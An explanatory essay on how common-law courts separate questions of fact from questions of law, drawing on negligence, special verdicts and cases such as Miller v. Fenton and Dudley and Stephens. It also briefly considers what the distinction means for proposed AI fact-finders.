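# Questions of fact and questions of law: how courts divide them, and what this shows about AI fact-finders

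## Who decides what in a court

Courts in common-law systems, which descend from English law, separate questions of fact from questions of law and often assign them to different people. A question of fact concerns what happened or what is the case, and the answer comes from the evidence. A question of law concerns what the legal rule is or means, and the answer holds for every case the rule covers. Nunn explains in *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice* (2021) that the classification influences who decides the question, how closely a higher court reviews the answer, which rules of evidence apply and how much weight the answer carries in later cases. The U.S. Supreme Court has called the line between fact and law "slippery," "elusive" and "vexing," and lawyers still argue about whether the two differ in kind.

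At a trial, witnesses testify, lawyers question them, and somebody has to decide whom to believe. In a jury trial, a group of ordinary citizens decides. For the Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes in England and Wales, officials pick jurors at random from the electoral register, according to the Open University's *Myths in law*. The judge runs the trial, rules on legal points as they come up, and instructs the jurors on the law before they deliberate. The *Handbook for Trial Jurors* from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania states that the judge determines the law and the jury decides the facts. Where there is no jury, the judge does both. A "fact-finder" is whoever decides the facts, whether a jury, a judge sitting alone or an official in a government agency.

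Jurors usually return a general verdict, simply "guilty" or "not liable," which they cannot reach from the facts alone. In *Sparf v. United States* (1895), which the law professor Peter Tiersma discusses in a history of jury instructions, the Supreme Court acknowledged that jurors must take the law from the judge and apply it to the facts. A judge can instead ask for a special verdict, in which jurors give written answers to factual questions only, but few judges do.

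The losing side may take the case to an appeal court. Appeal judges work from the written record of the trial and the lawyers' arguments, and do not normally hear witnesses. They decide questions of law for themselves but mostly let the trial court's findings of fact stand. *The Jury's Verdict*, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes a jury's decision on the facts as "usually final."

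### What the cyclist has to prove

Suppose a van hits a cyclist in the rain on a road with a 30 mph limit. One witness puts the van's speed at 38 mph and another at 29. The cyclist sues the driver for negligence, the legal claim for harm caused by carelessness, and the case goes to a jury in Massachusetts.

The official instruction for such cases in that state, *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024), sets out four elements, which are the separate things a plaintiff must prove to win:

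- the driver owed the cyclist a duty of care;
- the driver breached that duty, or in other words was negligent;
- the cyclist suffered injury or harm;
- the breach was a cause of the harm.

The cyclist needs all four elements. A cyclist with a broken leg and overwhelming proof of bad driving still loses if the same collision would have happened with a careful driver. Other formulations split causation in two, making five elements. Kelley and Wendt, in *What Judges Tell Juries About Negligence*, start from the five-part list and complain that the meaning of three of the five is "murky, at best." Jurors are formally responsible for applying two of those three to the facts, including breach of duty.

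A standard of proof fixes how sure the fact-finder must be. In a negligence claim the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, or "more likely true than not true" in the wording of a model instruction for the Massachusetts Superior Court, *General Negligence and Causation* (2025). In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is far more demanding. Suppose the jurors have heard both witnesses and think it about 60 percent likely that the van was doing 38. They should find that it was in the cyclist's claim, but they would have to acquit if the state prosecuted the driver for an offense that depended on that speed.

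Once the jurors in the civil case have found that the van was going 38 mph, they disregard the remaining 40 percent chance that it wasn't and go on to the next question as if the speed were certain. This causes trouble when a claim rests on several doubtful findings at once.

### Three steps to a decision

Any decision in the cyclist's case requires working out what happened, what the rule is, and whether the facts meet the rule. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the same three-part division in *Southam* (1997), also using negligence as its example. What "negligence" means is a question of law, what the defendant did is a question of fact, and whether the defendant's conduct satisfies the legal test is a question of mixed law and fact.

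The speed of the van belongs to the first step. Legal knowledge doesn't help to settle whether it was going 38 mph, but the question still isn't simple. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, Newman (2026), a long-serving federal appeals judge, observes that one apparent question of fact tends to contain many smaller ones. Before jurors arrive at a speed, they consider, more or less explicitly, how far away each witness was standing, whether both had a clear view, how good the light was, whether they can remember accurately what they saw, and whether either has a reason to favor one side.

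The rule that drivers owe reasonable care to other people on the road belongs to the second step. California judges, in much the same terms as judges in Massachusetts, tell juries that failing to use reasonable care in driving is negligence, as Justia's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2003) shows. The rule does not change with the weather or the driver, so a judge who misstated it would be making a mistake about every driver in the state. Judges also make value judgments at this step, and those judgments apply to everyone. Massachusetts courts treat the existence of a duty as a legal question and answer it by looking to "existing social values and customs and appropriate social policy," a phrase that *Motor Vehicle Negligence* quotes from the case law.

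Suppose all the jurors accept the figure of 38 mph and understand the rule. They still have to decide whether the driver was careless. The Superior Court's model instruction lists things for them to consider before they "make a judgment," including how likely an injury was, how serious it might have been, how obvious the risk should have been to the driver, and how much of a burden it would have been to avoid it.

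Whether a driver was careless is not plainly a question of fact. Two jurors can agree about the speed, the rain, the light and the distance at which the cyclist became visible, and still disagree about whether the driver was careless. One thinks that driving eight miles an hour over the limit on a wet road is careless, while the other thinks that sensible people do it every day. No further witness could settle the disagreement, because it isn't about anything a witness saw.

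Whether the driver was careless is not plainly a question of law either. A ruling that this driver was careless would give the next court little guidance, since the next case will involve a different speed, a drier road or a child on the sidewalk. The Canadian court used almost the same example in *Southam*, reasoning that a decision that driving at a certain speed on a certain road was negligent would have no great value as a precedent because its facts are too particular. The speed limit does not resolve the matter either. A driver at 29 mph can be careless if the rain is heavy enough, since the law requires more care when a lapse is likely to cause more harm. In Massachusetts, breaking a traffic law is evidence of negligence but is not conclusive. Many other states treat the violation of a safety statute as negligence in itself. In those states, the legislature has in effect carried out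 much of the third step in advance, and a finding of 38 mph largely decides the question of breach.

Lawyers call the question in this third step a mixed question of law and fact. The name is a little misleading because, as Newman points out, the factual and legal parts stay distinct, and federal courts generally use the phrase for applying the law to the facts. American authorities disagree on what sort of question this is. In Massachusetts, negligence is "ordinarily one of fact for the jury to decide," and a judge may take it from the jury only if no rational view of the evidence could support a finding of negligence. Newman thinks that applying a broad standard to particular facts sounds like a legal task, because it gives the standard a more precise meaning. The Supreme Court conceded in 1985, in a passage Newman quotes, that the choice of label is "sometimes as much a matter of allocation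 as it is of analysis," meaning that courts sometimes decide who should answer a question and pick the label to suit.

The standard of proof is awkward to apply at this step. Under the model instruction, the cyclist must show that the driver "more likely than not" failed to use reasonable care. A juror can easily understand being 60 percent sure that the van was going 38 mph, but it is much less clear what it means to be 60 percent sure that 38 mph was careless once every fact is settled. Perhaps she is unsure what most people would think, or has not quite made up her own mind. Jurors get no guidance on how to apply the standard to this kind of doubt.

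The elements do not correspond exactly to the three steps. For causation, whether a van at 30 mph would have hit the cyclist anyway is a question of fact, though an awkward one because it concerns something that never happened. But Massachusetts courts also require, where the point is in dispute, that the harm fall within the risks the driver should have foreseen, and they treat that limit as resting on "considerations of policy and pragmatic judgment." If the driver shows that the cyclist was careless as well, perhaps for riding without lights, the jurors must divide the negligence between the two in percentages, and a cyclist with more than 50 percent recovers nothing. A finding of 40 percent is a judgment about blame, although it looks like a measurement.

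### Why courts divide the work

Judges and scholars usually defend the division on four grounds: competence, legitimacy, uniform rules and the correction of error.

The most familiar reason for the division is competence. Someone who watched the witnesses can better judge which of them to believe. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this in *Housen v Nikolaisen* (2002), where an appeal court had overturned a trial judge's finding of negligence. A trial judge may have spent weeks or months on a case, while the appeal court gets a narrower view, often distorted by the rulings being appealed. Appeal judges are better placed to decide questions of law, because they sit in groups and have time to research and debate what a rule means. Competence is therefore a good reason to keep appeal judges from deciding how fast the van was going. It is a weaker reason to give that question to a jury, because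 the trial judge heard the same two witnesses and has probably heard many more in other cases.

The case for juries must therefore rest on something else, usually legitimacy. People may accept a decision from one body that they would resent from another, even if both would decide equally well. When the question is how carefully people ought to drive, there is some reason to ask people who use the roads and hold no office. Nunn goes further and argues that legitimacy typically explains the labels themselves, because courts treat an issue as one of fact or of law based on who ought to resolve it. Nunn also worries that the traditional view, on which fact and law are simply different categories, lets institutions accumulate power. For example, a court can take a question away from the jury by reclassifying it as a question of law.

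The third ground is that a rule should be the same for everyone. If each jury chose its own, drivers in Boston and Worcester might owe cyclists different duties. Tiersma recounts that even judges ran into trouble when each wrote their own instructions to jurors on the law, because appeal courts began reversing verdicts over errors in the wording. In the 1930s and 1940s a committee of California judges and lawyers drafted standard instructions, and most American courts now use something similar. These make the wording uniform, but "reasonable care under the circumstances" is loose enough that two juries could hear identical evidence of a van at 38 mph in the rain and reach opposite verdicts without either making a legal mistake.

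Finally, the division helps a higher court to find and correct mistakes. Appeal judges can check a trial judge's instruction against the law. They cannot watch the witnesses again, so they generally set aside a trial judge's findings of fact only when they have a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. This works best when they can tell which step went wrong, and often they cannot. On the Massachusetts model verdict slip, jurors answer yes or no to "Was DFT negligent?" (DFT stands for the defendant). If they answer no in the cyclist's case, they may have believed the witness who said 29, or they may have believed the witness who said 38 and thought the driving careful enough.

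All four grounds favor having judges decide what "reasonable care" means. They conflict over who should decide whether particular conduct was careless. Legitimacy favors the jury, while uniformity and the correction of error favor a judge who gives reasons. Newman suspects that courts settle this conflict differently from one subject to another. They want clear rules to guide the police on when they may search, so appeal courts closely review decisions about searches. Courts see less need for a precise rule about careful conduct in general, or less chance of writing one, so they leave negligence largely to juries.

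Some writers on AI now propose a similar division of labor between machines and people. Schneier, in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, expects AI to overtake people at fact-based tasks and value judgments to remain with humans. An AI fact-finder, in this sense, is an AI system that reports what is the case and leaves people to decide what follows from it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would pursue no goals of its own and would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. Human risk tolerances would determine which actions may go ahead. In the cyclist's case, such a system might report a 60 percent chance that the van was doing 38 mph and leave the jury to decide whether the driver was careless. But Bengio and colleagues would also have it estimate the probability that an action violates some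 plausible reading of a safety rule, which is a question of the third kind, like the question of carelessness.

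## Whether fact and law really differ in kind

There are two explanations for why a jury decides how fast the van was going and a judge decides what "reasonable care" means. The traditional one is that the questions differ in kind, and each goes to whoever is equipped to answer it. The other is that courts first decide who ought to answer a question, then call it fact or law to get that result. Which explanation is right matters to any plan for confining a decision-maker to the facts. An observer can check whether the decision-maker has crossed the boundary between fact and law if that boundary exists independently of the courts, but if courts draw it, they can also move it.

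James Bradley Thayer, who taught evidence at Harvard, gave the best-known nineteenth-century account in an 1890 article on law and fact in jury trials, and again in his 1898 treatise on evidence. Lawyers of his time often repeated a Latin maxim that judges do not answer questions of fact and jurors do not answer questions of law. Thayer thought this had never been strictly true, because judges had always decided a good many factual questions and had disguised some of them by calling them law. He defined a question of law as a question about what rule the courts are bound to enforce. Most of what remains is fact, including whether somebody behaved reasonably. So law and fact do differ in kind, but the difference does not determine whether the judge or the jury decides. A judge who rules that the van driver was careless has found a fact, even if the judge calls it a ruling of law.

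### The argument that there is no line

Thayer also noticed how much a fact-finder brings to the evidence. Thornburg's 2009 essay *Law, Facts, and Power* quotes his remark that in reasoning "not a step can be taken without assuming something which has not been proved." When a witness says "car," jurors assume it has an engine and four wheels. Thornburg infers that "car" is already a conclusion, as are "speeding," "careless" and "negligent." These conclusions range from the specific to the general, and she thinks the point at which courts start calling them "law" is arbitrary.

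A statement of law can also be as specific as a verdict. Proctor, in *Law and Fact in Administration* (2026), borrows an example from the U.S. tax authorities' guidance on who counts as an employee. Donna Lee sells cars for Bob Blue six days a week, on commission, under a sales manager who must approve her appraisals. Under the guidance, she is Bob's employee. Because the case is hypothetical, that conclusion is a very detailed statement of law, but the same sentence would be the verdict if a real Donna sued a real Bob. Judges have at various times called whether someone is an employee a question of law, a question of fact and a mixed question.

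Pardo and Allen (2017) draw the most sweeping conclusion in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction*, which first appeared in 2003. They deny that questions of fact and questions of law differ ontologically, epistemologically or analytically. An ontological distinction would be a difference in what the questions are about, but the content of the Massachusetts negligence rule is also a fact about the world, and a lawyer can get it wrong much as a witness can get a speed wrong. An epistemological distinction would be a difference in how people come to know the answers, but lawyers and jurors both collect material and draw inferences from it. An analytical distinction would be a definition that sorts every question into one category or the other, and Donna's case suggests that such a definition is hard to write.

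On their view, "law" and "fact" are labels for who has authority to decide, and courts hand out that authority for pragmatic reasons. Three factors drive the allocation:

- the relationship between judge and jury;
- the standard conventions about what the words "law" and "fact" mean;
- the difference between matters of general import and highly specific, local ones.

The van's speed is a question about one case, while the meaning of "reasonable care" is a general question. Whether 38 mph was careless falls somewhere between, so its classification as fact or law has to depend mostly on the relationship between judge and jury.

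The argument succeeds against anyone who expects a sharp boundary between fact and law. It is less convincing as a claim that they do not differ at all, because the two ends of a scale can be quite different. The factor of generality is a difference between the questions, not between the people who answer them. Mixed questions also don't prove that everything blends, because their legal and factual parts stay distinct, as *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* points out. Pardo and Allen have better support for their claim that courts do not reliably label questions according to any difference in kind.

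### Replies

*Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* (2004) replies to the critique of the distinction between fact and law. It accepts the critique as general legal theory but argues that the critique doesn't explain why judges use the words "fact" and "law" so consistently in practice. It proposes a test based on the type of reasoning a question requires. Under this test, a question is one of fact if it passes the judge's initial screening and requires inductive inferences about the events in dispute, such as inferring a speed from skid marks. All other questions are questions of law.

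Thornburg finds "a morass of inconsistency" in the case law. Courts treat whether punitive damages are excessive as a question of law, but the amount of compensatory damages as a question of fact. They treat whether a newspaper published a falsehood with "actual malice" (knowing that it was false, or not caring) as a question of law, but whether an employer intended to discriminate as a question of fact, though both concern somebody's state of mind. Nobody appeals over whether the speed of a van is a question of fact, so the reported disputes are mostly about borderline cases, and courts can be consistent in ordinary cases even if they are inconsistent in these. But a theory of the distinction has to be useful in the borderline cases.

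Sevelin (2019), in *What about the non-legal facts*, objects that the pragmatic account adds nothing to our understanding. Saying that a question goes to the judge because the judge is best placed to decide it doesn't explain what sort of question it is. Sevelin takes up a suggestion that Allen and Pardo made in passing and then dropped, that the real contrast is between legal facts and non-legal facts. This distinction has the advantage of accepting that the content of a statute is a fact while explaining why lawyers put it in a separate class, since different consequences attach to it inside a legal system and nowhere else. It helps less with the hard questions, because someone unsure whether "careless" is a matter of law or of fact will probably be just as unsure whether the driver's carelessness is a legal or a non-legal fact.

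Proctor offers the most developed defense of a firm line between fact and law, while conceding that pure statements of either kind are, philosophically speaking, factual. Proctor calls the distinction "not a theory of epistemology but a theory of authority." On this view, law consists only of rules that a decision-maker can derive from an authoritative source, such as a statute, and the fact-finder makes any further judgment needed to apply those rules to the case. Suppose a statute about railroads uses the word "adjacent," and a court can derive no more from it than "in proximity, contiguous or near to." Somebody still has to judge whether a spot five miles from a forty-mile railroad is adjacent to it, and Proctor would call that a question of fact.

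The reason is constitutional. Legislatures make law, while courts and agencies apply it. If the judgment about the five miles were law, whoever made it would be making law without permission. Kenneth Culp Davis, whose 1950 article shaped much of what American courts now do, argued instead that every application of a legal concept refines its meaning. In his view, application is therefore a legal question by nature, even if courts have practical reasons to leave it to an expert agency. Jeffrey Pojanowski, writing more recently, would call some of the same questions policy rather than fact or law.

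The formalist account depends on finding where the content of the source of law ends, and Proctor (2024), in *Rethinking Legislative Facts*, deliberately takes no position on how to find that point. The more a judge reads into "reasonable care", the less is left for the jury. The cyclist's case raises a further difficulty because negligence is part of the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Proctor limits the argument to generally applicable laws in federal court, and acknowledges that declaring law and applying it are harder to tell apart in the common law.

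Nunn explains the labels by legitimacy and agrees with Proctor that the distinction is about authority. But Nunn wants courts to stop looking for the true category and openly choose whichever decision-maker makes the process most legitimate. That would let the line move as views about institutions change, which Proctor considers a defect. In the early twentieth century, faith in expert agencies rose while faith in juries fell, and courts shifted questions accordingly, though the questions themselves had not changed. Proctor says that courts used to keep a question because it was one of law, but that it now counts as one of law because courts are the best place for it.

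Value judgments may be why the line between fact and law remains unsettled, a connection Simon (2023) draws in the title of *Value Judgments in Judicial Reasoning, and the Instability of the Fact-Law Distinction*. In the cyclist's case, neither the evidence nor the speed limit settles how much risk a driver may impose on other people to get home sooner. Lawyers can therefore always argue that the question is one of fact or one of law, and Thayer, Davis and Nunn can each describe the same verdict accurately.

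### Four hard items

The accounts can be compared by asking which of them would have told a lawyer in advance what label a court would use.

In American courts, the *meaning of a contract* is a question of law if the judge thinks the written words have only one reasonable meaning. If the words are ambiguous and the parties bring emails or testimony about what they intended, it usually becomes a question of fact for the jury. The test in *Questions of Fact in the Practice of Law* predicts this well, because working out what two people meant at a meeting takes the same sort of inference as working out how fast a van was going, while a plain text requires no such inference. Generality predicts it less well, since a contract between two firms concerns nobody else and judges still decide what the unambiguous ones mean. Generality fits Canadian law better. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Sattva*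 (2014) that interpreting a negotiated contract is a mixed question of fact and law. It then held in *Ledcor* (2016) that interpreting a standard-form contract is generally a question of law, because the same wording appears in many people's contracts. Proctor sets contracts and wills aside because they bind only the parties and their beneficiaries, and allows that courts might rightly treat them differently.

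The *content of foreign law* is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the labels "fact" and "law" track a difference in kind. Suppose the van's owner rented it from a French company and French law governs the rental. English courts treat the content of French law as a question of fact, which the parties prove through expert witnesses. American federal courts did the same until 1966, when Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure made it a question of law, though French law itself had not changed. Parliament long ago moved the question from English juries to judges, who therefore decide what English lawyers still call a question of fact, an arrangement Thayer would have found natural.

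Proctor asks what role a fact plays in resolving the dispute. Facts that supply a premise for the legal rule go to the judge, and facts to which the court applies the rule go to the fact-finder. Whether the legislature has repealed the homicide statute is therefore for the judge, and whether the defendant pulled the trigger is for the jury, though both are questions about the past. Proctor's test makes the content of French law a question of law, which is the modern federal label, rather than a question of fact, which is the English one. The test based on inferences about the events in dispute gives the same result, because the French civil code is not one of those events. Pardo and Allen's account can accommodate both labels, since conventions about the words may differ between countries and change over time, but for that reason it does not predict which label courts chose.

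The result is different when the van's owner relies on an *industry custom*, arguing that rental firms always inspect tires between customers. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every American state has adopted for sales and other commercial dealings, requires parties to prove the existence and scope of a trade usage as facts. If the usage is set out in a written trade code, however, interpreting the code is a question of law. Thayer's account predicts the basic rule, since courts are not bound to enforce a habit among firms merely because it exists. Sevelin's does too, because a trade habit looks like a non-legal fact. Generality would wrongly suggest a question of law, because a custom covers a whole industry. The inference test also has trouble, because what rental firms usually do is not part of the events in dispute. The rule for written trade codes is probably best explained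 by the old habit of giving documents to judges, which is a matter of allocation.

Finally, courts in negligence cases mostly call the *reasonableness* of conduct a question of fact and leave it to the jury, as Thayer and Proctor would expect. The inference test gives the wrong answer when the parties agree about everything that happened, because the jury still decides even though there is nothing left to infer about events. But courts treat malicious prosecution differently. A plaintiff who sues someone for accusing them of a crime must show that the accuser lacked reasonable or probable cause. Jurors may settle what the accuser knew, but the judge decides whether it amounted to good cause. Judges have long worried that jurors would sympathize with an acquitted plaintiff and that people would stop reporting crimes. Nunn's account explains the different treatment best, because the two questions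 are otherwise very alike and the reason for separating them concerns whose decision would be acceptable.

Courts have even treated the word "negligent" as both fact and law within a single type of lawsuit. Thornburg describes a 1907 Indiana case in which a worker complained that a railroad crew had "carelessly and negligently" let a freight car loose on the track where he was working. The court disregarded those words as legal conclusions and found the complaint inadequate. If the case had reached trial, the jury would ordinarily have decided whether the crew was careless.

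None of the accounts gets all four items right. The test based on inferences does best with contracts and with foreign law in federal courts, and Thayer's does best with custom and ordinary negligence. Explanations based on allocation can cover everything, but often only once the result is known. The most defensible reading seems to be that asking what happened really differs from asking what the rule is, and that courts follow this distinction unless they have a reason to prefer a different decision-maker.

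### The confession in *Miller v. Fenton*

The remark that labeling is sometimes a matter of allocation comes from a murder case. In 1973 New Jersey detectives questioned Frank Miller for 58 minutes about the killing of a 17-year-old girl. One of them told Miller, falsely, that officers had found blood on his front stoop. He also presented himself as a friend and insisted that whoever had done it needed medical help, not punishment. Miller confessed, then went into what the detective called a state of shock, and an ambulance took him to the hospital. The New Jersey courts disagreed over whether the confession was voluntary, and the state's highest court held that it was.

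Miller then asked a federal court to review his imprisonment. A federal statute required that court to presume that the state courts' findings of fact were correct, so it mattered whether "voluntary" was a finding of fact. The federal appeals court thought it was and deferred to the state courts. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one in 1985 and held that voluntariness is a legal question, which federal judges must decide for themselves.

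Some of the Court's reasons for having federal judges review the voluntariness of confessions independently concerned the nature of the question. Voluntariness depends partly on whether the police broke Miller's will, but also on whether their methods are compatible with a system that presumes innocence, which no amount of evidence about the interrogation can settle. Other reasons were unrelated to the nature of the question. Nearly fifty years of precedent supported independent review, and Congress had modeled the statute on a decision that assumed it. The Court expressly set aside whether voluntariness was "analytically more akin to a fact or a legal conclusion," and considered who was better placed to decide it. Once a state judge has established what the officers said and how long the questioning lasted, that judge has no appreciable advantage over a federal judge in deciding whether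 it was acceptable. Interrogations also happen in secret, and courts are reluctant to throw out a confession that seems true, so the risk of a mistake is higher and a further check is worth having.

The Court had earlier treated a juror's impartiality and a defendant's mental competence to stand trial as questions of fact under the same statute, though both involve applying a legal standard. It distinguished them from the voluntariness of a confession, reasoning that the trial judge sees the person and can assess demeanor. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting alone, found it difficult to draw that distinction sensibly.

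In its remark about allocation, the Court said only that the distinction between fact and law sometimes depends on who is better positioned to decide the issue. It confined that point to cases in which Congress has not spoken and the issue lies between "a pristine legal standard and a simple historical fact." Writers sometimes quote the remark as if the Court had adopted the view that there is no distinction at all. But how long the interrogation lasted remained a question of fact, and the state court's answer still bound the federal judges in most circumstances. The case is good evidence that allocation decides how courts classify questions between those two extremes, but it doesn't support extending that idea to pure questions of law or simple questions of historical fact.

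### Who gains from the label

If courts choose where to draw the line, at least in the middle cases, the choice nearly always falls to a judge. Judges are not neutral, since calling a question "law" gives it to them to decide. Thornburg makes this charge against *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), in which a Muslim man detained after the September 11 attacks sued the attorney general and the director of the FBI. The Supreme Court told trial judges to ignore any "legal conclusions" in a complaint and then ask whether what remained was plausible. It dismissed as a mere conclusion the allegation that the two officials had agreed to harsh detention because of his religion, race or national origin. It accepted as factual the allegation that they had approved a policy of holding detainees in highly restrictive conditions, though four of the nine justices saw no such distinction between the two allegations.

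Thornburg argues that *Iqbal* shifted power in three ways. Trial judges gained power from juries, because they could end a case before a jury heard it. Appeal judges gained power from trial judges, because they review questions of law without deference. The Supreme Court gained power from Congress and the committee that drafts procedural rules, because it changed the rule on complaints without going through them. The drafters of the federal rules had abandoned the distinction between pleading facts and pleading law in the 1930s, after decades of expensive quarrels over it. Courts cited *Iqbal* more than 3,300 times within six months of the decision.

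An AI fact-finder would raise the same issue, because whoever writes its list of "factual" questions decides how much judgment to leave to the system in addition to finding facts. If the list includes "Was the driver careless?", the system is doing most of the jury's job.

Officials outside the courts can also draw the line between fact and law, by making rules in advance. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the Securities and Exchange Commission accuses of fraud are entitled to a jury in federal court, and that the agency may not try them before its own officials. Proctor points out that two of the three antifraud provisions at issue came from the agency's own regulations. Such regulations specify which conduct counts as fraudulent or manipulative, and there is good evidence that jurors traditionally made such judgments as part of finding the facts. Courts that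 accept the regulations as "law" will instruct jurors to follow them, so even if Jarkesy gets a jury, the agency will already have answered some of the questions that juries used to decide.

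## How a special verdict confines a jury to facts

A judge who wants jurors to decide only the facts has to separate the factual questions from the legal ones and give the jurors a list of the factual ones. In American federal courts, *Rule 49* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which took effect in 1938, authorizes judges to do this in civil trials. The rule sets out two alternatives to the ordinary general verdict.

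| Form | What the judge explains | What the jurors answer | Who draws the legal conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict | The law governing the whole claim | Who wins, and how much | The jurors |
| Special verdict | Whatever the jurors need to answer the questions | A written finding on each issue of fact | The judge |
| General verdict with written questions | The law governing the whole claim, and the questions | Who wins, plus findings on one or more issues of fact | The jurors, subject to a check by the judge |

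In the third form, the jurors still decide who wins, but their written answers let the judge check that decision. Suppose they find for the cyclist but also write that the cyclist's leg was broken before the van arrived. The judge may give judgment for the driver based on that answer, send the jurors back to deliberate further, or order a new trial. If the answers contradict each other as well as the verdict, the judge cannot enter judgment and must either send the jurors back or order a new trial.

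Special verdicts began as a protection for jurors. Lipscomb (1940), in *Special Verdicts Under the Federal Rules*, traces them to an English statute of 1285. At the time, if a second, larger jury declared a verdict false, in law or in fact, the original jurors could lose their property and go to prison. The statute let jurors in land disputes state what had happened and leave the judges to decide whether it was wrongful dispossession. Under federal Rule 49, the trial judge, rather than the jurors, chooses whether to use a special verdict.

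### Telling the forms apart

In *Wei Zhang v. American Gem Seafoods, Inc*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to decide which kind of verdict a jury had returned. Zhang Wei, a manager, said that a seafood company had fired him because he was Chinese, and the jurors had filled in a form with thirteen questions. Judge Nelson (2003) held that the number of questions doesn't matter. Jurors return a special verdict only if they find facts and leave the court to work out the legal result. If they announce only the legal result of each claim, they return general verdicts. If they announce the legal result and also find facts, they return a general verdict with written questions.

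Eleven of the thirteen questions asked whether the jurors found for Zhang or how much money they awarded, so their answers on the discrimination claims were general verdicts. The other two questions asked whether the employer had willfully withheld wages, and how much. Those answers were a special verdict, because the judge then applied the state law that doubles such wages.

The classification mattered because the jurors had held the companies liable for discrimination but cleared their president, and had found discrimination under federal law but not under a very similar state law. Nelson let both results stand. Courts in that circuit do not overturn general verdicts for contradicting each other unless one is a legal precondition of the other, but they must address contradictory findings of fact.

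Nelson acknowledged that the test has a gap. Jurors also reach legal conclusions on smaller points, such as whether a defense succeeds, and the court had found "no precise label" for these. The test also does not always control. *Don’t let self-inflicted errors on the verdict form torpedo your verdict*, an article for trial lawyers in Advocate, contrasts it with an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Floyd v. Laws* (1991), under which a form is a special verdict if the trial judge called it one. In *Lister v. City of Las Vegas*, Judge Brown (2025) relied on *Floyd* to treat a form as a special verdict even though the jurors had answered whether the city discriminated "in violation of Title VII," the federal law against discrimination at work. Under Nelson's test, that answer looks much more like a legal result than a finding of fact.

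### A form for the cyclist's case

A short special verdict form for the collision between the van and the cyclist might run like this:

1. How fast was the van going just before the collision? ____ mph
2. How far away was the bicycle when the driver could first have seen it? ____ feet
3. Was the driver negligent? Yes / No. *If no, stop here.*
4. Did the driver's negligence cause the cyclist's injuries? Yes / No. *If no, stop here.*
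5. Did the cyclist's own negligence contribute to the injuries? Yes / No. *If no, go to question 7.*
6. What percentage of the negligence was the driver's, and what percentage the cyclist's?
7. What sum would fully compensate the cyclist? $____

Questions 1 and 2 are purely factual. Question 3 requires the jurors to decide whether the driving was careless, which is a mixed question of fact and law that a special verdict was supposed to leave to the judge. They cannot answer it without a definition of negligence, so the judge has to instruct them on the law. The judge still combines the answers and declares who wins, but this takes little further judgment.

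Removing question 3 would be hard because the judge would then have to decide whether driving at 38 mph was careless using only the jurors' written answers. The form would need questions about the rain, the light, and every other circumstance that might matter, including some that no lawyer had thought of. Courts mostly treat negligence as a question of fact, so arguably question 3 belongs on the form and the special verdict is working as intended.

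State practice is similar. *An appellate perspective on verdict forms* (Gusdorff, 2021) explains that California's statute requires a special verdict to state conclusions of fact, not the evidence that proves them. Under such a rule, the speed of the van could count as mere evidence and "the driver was negligent" as the conclusion. North Carolina went furthest. In an 1890 case that Lipscomb cites, its courts saw no error in a single question that combined whether the plaintiff was injured with whether the defendant's negligence was responsible, so that a jury answering it decided nearly the whole claim.

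### How a judge obtained a verdict in *Dudley and Stephens*

In the most famous special verdict in English law, the jurors were not asked to draw the legal conclusion. In July 1884 an English yacht sank in the South Atlantic, and its crew of four took to an open boat with two tins of turnips and no water. On the twentieth day the captain, Thomas Dudley, killed the cabin boy, Richard Parker, who was lying helpless after drinking seawater. The mate, Edwin Stephens, had agreed to the killing. The third man, Edmund Brooks, had not, but all three ate from the body until a ship picked them up four days later. They made no secret of what they had done, and some people in Falmouth, where they landed, saw them as heroes, according to Canestrini Lex's *Lifeboat case*. The home secretary consulted the government's two senior lawyers and ordered a prosecution, as Solicitors Journal's *Who ate the cabin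 boy?* recounts.

A sympathetic jury might well have acquitted, but the trial judge, Baron Huddleston, prevented this. The legal historian Brian Simpson, in *Cannibalism and the Common Law* (1984), describes how Huddleston told the jurors that they could either convict, as he directed, or return a special verdict. He had already written one, and he read it to them paragraph by paragraph, getting their assent as he went.

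Much of the verdict is plain narrative: what the men ate, how long they went without water, that they drew no lots, that the boy never consented. Other passages are estimates about things that never happened. The jurors found that the men would probably have died within the four days if they had not eaten the boy, that the boy would probably have died before them, and that there was "no appreciable chance" of saving life except by killing someone. These estimates helped the defense. The jurors then found that, assuming any necessity to kill anybody, there was no greater necessity to kill the boy than one of the men, which helped the prosecution. The assumption let them compare the possible victims without finding whether a killing was necessary.

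The jurors ended by saying they did not know whether the killing was murder. They asked for the court's advice and added that, if the court thought it was murder, they found both men guilty of it.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge and four other judges unanimously held that the killing was murder. The law excused killing in self-defense, but it treated extreme hunger as a temptation, not a necessity, so findings about the men's chances of survival could not excuse them. Coleridge also reasoned that a ship might have come the next day or never, and that either way the killing would have been "unnecessary and profitless." He left out the jury's finding that a ship came on the fourth day and that the men would probably have been dead by then had they not fed on the body. The judges thus reasoned loosely about the findings even though the special verdict had separated them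 from the legal conclusion.

The defense lawyer, Arthur Collins, objected that Huddleston had never put the closing clause, which made a conditional finding of guilt, to the jurors. Coleridge replied that it expressed what they had meant, in wording that criminal courts had used for at least a century. Without some such clause, the verdict would have stated facts without convicting anyone. The lawyers had also revised other parts of the text in front of the five judges, well after the trial. The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown reduced this to six months in prison. The special verdict kept the jurors from applying the law themselves, a power that criminal juries in America have been especially reluctant to give up.

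### The case against the general verdict

In civil cases, the main argument for special verdicts is that general verdicts reveal too little. Edson Sunderland, a law professor, made this argument in a 1920 article, *Verdicts, General and Special*. Jurors can get the facts, the law or its application wrong, and nobody can find out which, because courts do not let them testify about how they reached their decision. The yes or no on the Massachusetts verdict slip, for example, doesn't show what the jurors concluded about the van's speed.

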